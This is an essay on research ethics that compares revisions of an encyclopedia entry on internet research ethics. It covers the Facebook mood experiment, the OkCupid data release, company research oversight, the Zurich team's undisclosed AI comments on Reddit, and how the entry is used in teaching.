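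The point about filtering is better. Facebook was already choosing about 300 of the 1,500 updates available to an average user, so the researchers were not interfering with an unfiltered feed. If Facebook may choose posts to keep people on the site, it seems odd to forbid it from finding out whether its choices make them unhappy. A group of ethicists also warned that harsh attacks could discourage research, and a company that gets into trouble for publishing an experiment can stop publishing. However, many users did not know that Facebook filtered their feeds, so they had not accepted the ordinary filtering either. *Untangling research and practice*, an essay on the affair, argues that growing discomfort with big data fuelled the anger, and that people debating review boards and consent forms missed this.

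Hancock defended the lack of prior consent by arguing that online experiments are too common for people to opt in to each one. He proposed telling them afterwards, with details of the study and someone to contact. Grimmelmann replied that if the risk of spoiling results could outweigh consent, "informed consent would never be viable." He is right that inconvenience to researchers can't be enough to justify skipping consent. But a board might well have granted this experiment the kind of waiver that Hudson and Bruckman suggested for chatroom studies, with an explanation afterwards. Facebook could have messaged every subject in the feed it had altered, so it had little excuse for not telling them later.

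Researchers may also have had a less intrusive way to study the question. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed for a week a random sample of Twitter users and the posts they saw, without changing anything. They used a statistical baseline to discount some other explanations, such as friends already being alike. An experiment rules out such explanations more convincingly, so their study was not a perfect substitute for one.

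### The OkCupid release

In May 2016, Emil Kirkegaard, a master's student at Aarhus University in Denmark, and Julius Bjerrekær published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. They had used a program to copy the profiles between November 2014 and March 2015. The dataset included usernames, ages, locations, sexual preferences and answers to thousands of personal questions. Kirkegaard was asked on Twitter whether he had tried to anonymise it, and he replied, "No. Data is already public."

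In *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset*, Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær (2016) defend their work more fully. They say that anyone could find many of the profiles through Google, and that OkCupid's terms warned users that whatever they submitted might become public. They add that users could mark answers as private, and that their program could not copy those answers. They compare their work to taking pictures in an ordinary pub. They kept the usernames partly to study them, for example to see whether people with "hot" in their names thought themselves more attractive. They had no review board because they did the research privately, and they saw no need for consent, pointing out that OkCupid experimented on its users without asking.

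Their best point is that users could mark answers as private, which gave them a real choice. But as Hackett (2016) explains in *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users*, the other answers were not open to everyone. To see someone's answer, even one about their sex life, a reader had to log in and answer the same question first.

Zimmer responded in an article for PRIM&R, *OkCupid and the Ethics of Big Data Research*, noting that the Harvard researchers who released Facebook profiles in 2008 had used the same defence. He argued that users often misjudge who will see their information, but this argument is weaker for OkCupid than for Facebook because OkCupid had a simple private option. Zimmer (2018), in *Addressing Conceptual Gaps in Big Data Research Ethics*, gave a better answer by applying contextual integrity. Users had shared facts about themselves with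 possible partners who gave something in return, and the dataset made those facts available to anyone for any purpose. That objection holds even if every user understood the settings.

The data was also easy to trace to people. Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought more than 10,000 of them would be easy to identify. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær released no photographs because face recognition software could match them to Facebook, but a reused username can link a profile to a person's other accounts in much the same way.

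The users had little say in what happened next. OkCupid had the dataset taken down with a copyright claim, which protects the company's property rather than its customers' privacy. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær say that their paper came out that November and that the Danish data protection agency dropped its inquiry in July 2017. In the United States, a university project on such data might also have escaped full review, because the rules exempt some research on existing public datasets on the assumption that it poses little risk. Metcalf (2017) calls that assumption a misconception because people can combine those datasets with others.

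### Research inside companies

Facebook was unusual mainly in publishing its research. Buchanan and Zimmer write that nearly all online companies test theories on their users' data, and that few put internal studies through formal ethical review unless a university is involved. OkCupid, for example, told some pairs of users that they were a 90% match when it had scored them as a 20% match, to see whether they would message each other. According to Puschmann and Bozdag, these pairs exchanged nearly as many messages as pairs who really were good matches.

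Facebook responded to the scandal by setting up its own review process. Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, who helped run it, described it in 2016 as a series of training sessions and checkpoints built into the company's existing structure. Buchanan and Zimmer call such efforts laudable but open to improvement. They quote the information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who objected that Facebook's approach "innovates on process but tells us little about the ethical values" behind its products. Reviewers are also in a poor position to stop a study their employer profits from. In a 2019 study of people doing ethics work in Silicon Valley companies, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd found considerable tension between that work and the business model.

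Buchanan and Zimmer then extend the argument to artificial intelligence. Researchers have trained software to guess sexual orientation from dating profile photos, and to recognise faces using YouTube videos of transgender people. In both cases the material was public, but the people in it had not consented. Buchanan and Zimmer also cite Jennifer King and Caroline Meinhardt (2024), who point out that organisations can infer mental illness or sexual orientation from harmless-looking data such as searches. Consent is especially weak here, because someone who agrees to share her searches may have no idea what they reveal. The revised Common Rule partly covers this, since it applies to researchers who "generate" identifiable private information as well as those who collect it. But it generally doesn't apply to research that a company funds itself.

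For companies, Buchanan and Zimmer suggest outside audits, more openness about algorithms and external boards for risky projects. They don't explain who would appoint such a board or what would make a company obey it.

### What could replace consent?

Carpenter and Dittrich's idea of reviewing "human harming" research works well for OkCupid. A board that asked who could get hurt would have noticed the usernames, whether or not the data counted as public. The idea works less well for the Facebook experiment, where the measured effect on each person was almost nothing. If Facebook wronged its users, the wrong was mostly in treating them as test subjects without asking them, and a review based only on harm could miss that.

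Katie Shilton, Zimmer and colleagues addressed this in a 2021 manifesto on awareness and power in data science. They argued, according to Buchanan and Zimmer, that consent alone is insufficient because users often don't understand how others use their data. They asked researchers to be open and accountable, give users more control, and consider who has power over whom. Their focus on awareness and power better explains the anger at Facebook, which knew about the experiment and could stop it when its users could do neither. But their proposal is hard to apply, because a board can check whether the sociologist posted a notice on the forum but has no obvious test for whether she gave the forum's members enough power.

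In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford tried an "ethics and society review". Researchers seeking money from a university AI programme had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responded, and the programme held back the grant until the process was complete. This fills a gap, because under the Common Rule ethics boards should not weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. In the first year the panel handled 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers surveyed said it had influenced their design. Buchanan and Zimmer cite the paper in support of their proposals for companies, but the panel's power came from controlling a grant, and a company that pays for its own research has no such funder to satisfy.

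All these proposals respond to the objection that getting consent isn't feasible at this scale. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz put the objection well in 2014 when they asked how anyone could give notice of queries that nobody has thought of yet. It is strong for old datasets whose contributors are hard to trace, but much weaker for experiments, because a researcher who can change what people see can usually also message them.

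Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. They wanted to know how persuasive AI could be, and they did this without telling anyone on the forum. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For others, the researchers used AI to guess a user's age, sex and politics from past posts and tailored the argument to fit. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Buchanan and Zimmer do not discuss it in their July 2025 revision.

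The Zurich team argued that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable and that the study's benefits outweighed its risks. Other researchers condemned the study, including Casey Fiesler, who called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen and rejected the idea that deceiving an online community was low-risk. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's old discussions without experimenting on its members. So even if getting consent was impossible, the team had not shown that it needed to do this experiment. The team also disclosed the experiment only after it had finished posting comments, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After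 the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

In December 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked in the Federal Register (2024) whether it should write ethical guidelines for research with "pervasive data", meaning data about people gathered through online services. It acknowledged that the Common Rule does not cover all such research. The guidelines would have been voluntary and aimed at independent researchers using platforms' data, so they would have done little about a company's experiments on its own users. COGR, an association of research institutions, urged the agency to work with other federal funders so that researchers would not face several similar sets of rules.

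Comments on the proposal closed on 15 January 2025, five days before a new administration took office. Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *NTIA ethical guidelines for research with pervasive data*, lists nothing after that date and gives the proposal's status as "processing consultation". Academics have continued the work without the agency. A council at George Washington University took up the disagreements in the comments, and IDDP's *Ethical Use of Pervasive Data for Research* (2025) presents the council's list of actions for researchers, funders and civil society.

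## How has the entry changed, and how is it used in teaching?

Facebook's experiment on moods and the OkCupid data release are central to the current entry, but both became public after Buchanan and Zimmer first wrote it. Their archived 2012 text covers privacy, recruitment, consent, research on minors and cloud computing. It has no section on big data or on research inside companies. Both sections were still missing from the spring 2016 edition, almost two years after the Facebook scandal, but they appear in the January 2021 text.

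Buchanan and Zimmer therefore added them during those five years, probably early on. Every work they cited in the 2021 section on companies dates from 2014 or 2016, except for a 2019 study of Silicon Valley. This is consistent with their drafting the section in 2016 and adding to it later, but doesn't prove it.

| | 2012 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big data and company research | No section | Two sections | Two sections, with proposals for companies |
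| Research on minors | Subsection | Subsection | Passing mentions of age checks |
| Contextual integrity | Citation only | Citation only | Named and recommended |
| Sample consent statements | Six | Six | Four |
| Links to boards' own guidelines | Six | Six | None |
| Conclusion | No | No | Yes |

### Changes that are easy to miss

One of the most important changes is to a sentence about consent. In 2012 Buchanan and Zimmer reported general agreement in the United States that researchers don't need consent for publicly available *data sets*. They cited a federal advisory committee's 2002 recommendations about "public use data files", which are typically survey or census records that an agency has prepared for release. By 2021 they had widened the claim to publicly available data "such as public Twitter feeds", but still relied on the 2002 recommendations. The wider claim is less well supported,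 because nobody checks tweets for identifying details before they become public.

In 2025, Buchanan and Zimmer added the warning that visibility does not necessarily imply consent. Before that, they had said only that the ideas of public and private were much more complex online. The two positions that fit together awkwardly in the current text therefore come from different revisions, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

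Revision has caused other problems. In 2021 Buchanan and Zimmer described Zimmer and Chapman's survey simply as a study of review boards, but in 2025 they added the inaccurate reference to boards at 77 institutions. They also changed the date of Buchanan and Ess's survey, without explanation, from 2006 in the first edition to 2008 in the later ones.

A stranger leftover comes after the discussion of "human harming research", where Buchanan and Zimmer refer to "these two conceptual notions" but have described only one. The 2012 version also included "human non-subjects research", a category Kyle Brothers and Ellen Wright Clayton had proposed for studies that use people's tissue or data after someone has removed the identifying details. US rules generally don't treat these people as human subjects, yet a researcher may still be able to work out who they are. Buchanan and Zimmer had cut the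 idea from the main text by 2021, which is a pity because it describes the sociologist's archive of insomnia threads very well once she has deleted the usernames.

### What readers gained in 2025

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notice of the July 2025 revision lists changes to the main text, bibliography and notes. Buchanan and Zimmer brought AI training datasets into their definition of internet research, although in 2021 they had already discussed software trained on dating photos. They used the review of Reddit studies in their sections on privacy and recruitment. They also wrote a conclusion that mostly restates the entry's themes.

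Buchanan and Zimmer improved their treatment of contextual integrity more. In the earlier editions, they told researchers to consider "more nuanced theories of privacy" and cited Nissenbaum in brackets. Now they name her theory and describe how Zimmer applied it to public data. But they still don't list what a researcher has to compare, such as who receives the information and on what terms, so a student couldn't apply the theory from the entry alone.

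The new material on European law is thin. Buchanan and Zimmer mention the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, both from 2022, in an opening question about how to balance access to data against privacy, but never return to either law. The omission matters because the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to some of their data, which could be a lawful alternative to scraping.

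Some smaller updates would be more useful to a review board. The 2012 and 2021 editions stated that US law did not treat internet addresses as personally identifiable, except in health data. The current entry explains that US law is fragmented, and that federal rules on children's privacy and a California privacy law both count these addresses as personal information. It also updates the advice on certificates of confidentiality, the legal protection that Bull and McFarlane obtained before recording chatrooms. In 2012 researchers could choose to get one, but the National Institutes of Health now automatically issues one to researchers it funds whose projects include identifiable, sensitive information.

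### What they lost

The most serious loss is the subsection on minors. Suppose a 15-year-old girl answers the sociologist's call for volunteers and says she can't sleep because her parents fight at night. Parental consent is normally a safeguard, but asking her parents for it could reveal what she has posted and make things worse at home. In 2012 and 2021, Buchanan and Zimmer included advice on this kind of problem from Merle Spriggs, an Australian bioethicist. Spriggs thought parental consent might be needed when a young person was identifiable, but warned that seeking it could put someone from a dysfunctional home at risk. It could also give the researcher more identifying details.

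Buchanan and Zimmer had also suggested ways to check ages, such as asking for a participant's age and later for her year of birth. This might catch a careless teenager, though a determined one could get past it. The subsection mistakenly gave seven as the minimum age at which a child could agree to take part. The federal regulation it cited sets no minimum and requires boards to consider each child's age, maturity and psychological state. Even so, an imperfect discussion was better than none, because a researcher on an open forum can rarely be sure that everyone there is an adult.

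The endnotes still touch on the subject. In *Notes to Internet Research Ethics*, Buchanan and Zimmer (2025) list the conditions under which a board may waive consent, and they cite section 46.408(c), among other regulations. That section lets a board waive parental permission where it would not reasonably protect the child, for example when the child is neglected or abused. This is the provision the sociologist needs, but she would have to look up the section number to learn that.

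The cuts to the sample consent wording are odd because Buchanan and Zimmer kept the less candid examples. They still quote four reassurances to participants, from "No others will have access to the data" to a description of the encryption on the researcher's laptop. They removed two warnings about risks. In one, participants acknowledged that online communications might be hacked and agreed to take part anyway. In the other, from Canada, participants learned that a US company would store their survey answers, so US authorities might be able to see them.

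Both warnings were flawed. The hacking clause was so general that people could learn almost nothing from it, and the Canadian one named a US security bill that Congress never passed. But participants could learn from the Canadian wording who would hold their answers and which country's laws would apply. Buchanan and Zimmer say that researchers must now be less certain about how safe data will be, but the promises that remain in the entry illustrate this poorly.

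Buchanan and Zimmer have always told researchers to respect a site's terms when recruiting. In 2025 they cut advice to show the terms to the review board and describe them to participants. They also cut a sentence, based on work by Fiesler, Beard and Keegan, that encouraged researchers to consider the source of the data and the goals of the research when weighing a possible breach of the terms. A researcher who wanted to scrape a housing site to find out whether it discriminated against Black tenants could have used that sentence to argue her case to a board. She would find less support in the current entry, even though Buchanan and Zimmer now mention that platforms are restricting access to data.

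Board members also lost the list of guidelines that used to end the entry. It linked to policies from universities such as Penn State and Connecticut, and in 2021 to a Berkeley table for assessing the risk of a breach. There was a case for dropping these links, since links to university pages soon go out of date. But many boards have doubted their own expertise, and a small college writing its first policy on internet research could have started from one of the listed policies. The entry still links to standards from professional bodies and to Norway's national guidelines.

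The passage on the Facebook experiment may be the best of the cut material for a seminar. In it, Buchanan and Zimmer asked whether accepting Facebook's terms amounted to consent, whether the company should have explained the experiment to users afterwards, and whether industry research should go through internal review. They also quoted Christian Rudder of OkCupid, who told internet users that "you're the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time". Rudder's blog post remains in the bibliography, but the text no longer includes his argument, so students now read the criticism of company experiments without the bluntest defence of them.

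### From description to recommendation

Zimmer called the entry descriptive when he announced it in 2012, but it already contained instructions. He and Buchanan wrote that researchers "must follow the terms of the site" when recruiting and must make sure they don't exploit people doing paid tasks on Mechanical Turk. They also quoted others' demands for reform, including Carpenter and Dittrich's call for a "paradigm shift" in how boards think about protecting people.

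Buchanan and Zimmer now call for reform in their own voice. In 2021 they ended their discussion of companies by reporting that ethics staff in Silicon Valley struggled against the business model. In 2025 they added that there is an "urgent need for industry-specific ethical frameworks that go beyond self-regulation". They also made a smaller edit in the same direction, replacing the introduction's mention of "tiered" models of informed consent with "imperfect" ones.

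The change does not appear throughout the entry. In 2012, Buchanan and Zimmer wrote that researchers must ensure that recruitment does not lead to anyone being identified. Now, drawing on the Reddit review, they write that researchers must assess whether recruitment could expose someone without explicit consent. The new requirement is weaker but more realistic on a forum where anyone can search for a username.

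Buchanan and Zimmer have become bolder about what companies should do and less specific about what individual researchers should do. Their call for stronger oversight of companies is reasonable, but newcomers may mistake it for a neutral summary of the field because it appears in an encyclopedia. I think the loss of practical detail is the bigger problem for teaching, because a student can agree that companies need outside oversight and still not know how to study a forum that teenagers use.

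### Is it assigned in courses?

The available evidence supports the claim that people list the entry as a resource, but not that instructors assign it or that it has changed what they teach.

The clearest listing comes from the Economic and Social Research Council, which funds social science in the UK and is part of the public body UKRI. Its guidance page, UKRI's *Internet mediated research*, lists the entry last among nine links for further information. The council last updated the page on 12 May 2025, so whoever chose the link had seen an edition that still covered minors. The listing shows that a major funder recommends the entry, but not that applicants read it. Those who do will find a good deal about the Common Rule, which doesn't govern most British research.

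The Embassy of Good Science, an online guide to research ethics and integrity, cited the January 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry within two months, as a source for its page on internet research ethics. The page also used other sources, including for the case of Debbie Swenson, an American blogger who invented a teenager with terminal leukaemia and convinced readers that the girl had died.

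Neither page shows that any course has assigned the entry. Instructors very likely have, because it is free, refereed and covers the whole field in one place, but this is a guess based on its convenience. A dated syllabus that lists the entry, or a training module that required it, would be better evidence. Citation counts would be poor evidence of teaching use, since they mostly measure use by people who publish.

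An instructor who does assign the entry should choose a specific edition. The ordinary web address leads to the latest text, so a class that used it for the section on minors would have lost that reading in July 2025. The archived 2021 edition would be better for a class on consent, and the current one for a class on AI or company research.

### The Association's guidelines

The entry's effect on what people teach is even harder to show, because Buchanan and Zimmer also helped write its main alternative, the ethics guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers. The association issued the first version in 2002. Buchanan wrote the second with Annette Markham in 2012, and Zimmer wrote the third with Aline Shakti Franzke, Anja Bechmann and Ess in 2020.

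Markham and Buchanan's guidelines set out questions for researchers to work through, such as how they will store their data and what issues might arise with minors or vulnerable people. These questions would help the sociologist plan her study more than the entry would. The entry is better for finding out what US rules require and how scholars have disagreed about them. The 2025 cuts have made the guidelines more necessary, since someone who reads only the entry may never think to ask about minors.

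The entry's influence is very hard to separate from that of the guidelines. The entry takes its definition of the field partly from the 2002 guidelines, and it first appeared in the same year as their second version. If a lecturer added internet research to her course in 2013, the date alone couldn't show which of them had prompted her. The British council's page links to both, but it still links to the 2012 guidelines rather than the 2020 ones, which suggests that such lists can go years without much attention.

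The entry's influence on teaching is also hard to distinguish from that of Buchanan and Zimmer's other work. A class on the Harvard Facebook profiles might come from Zimmer's 2010 article, one on the three phases of internet research from Buchanan's 2016 handbook chapter, and one on the field's history from her chapter in the anthology by Zimmer and Kinder-Kurlanda. A handout that reproduced the entry's own list of board guidelines would be stronger evidence of the entry's influence, as would an instructor's account of why she changed her course.
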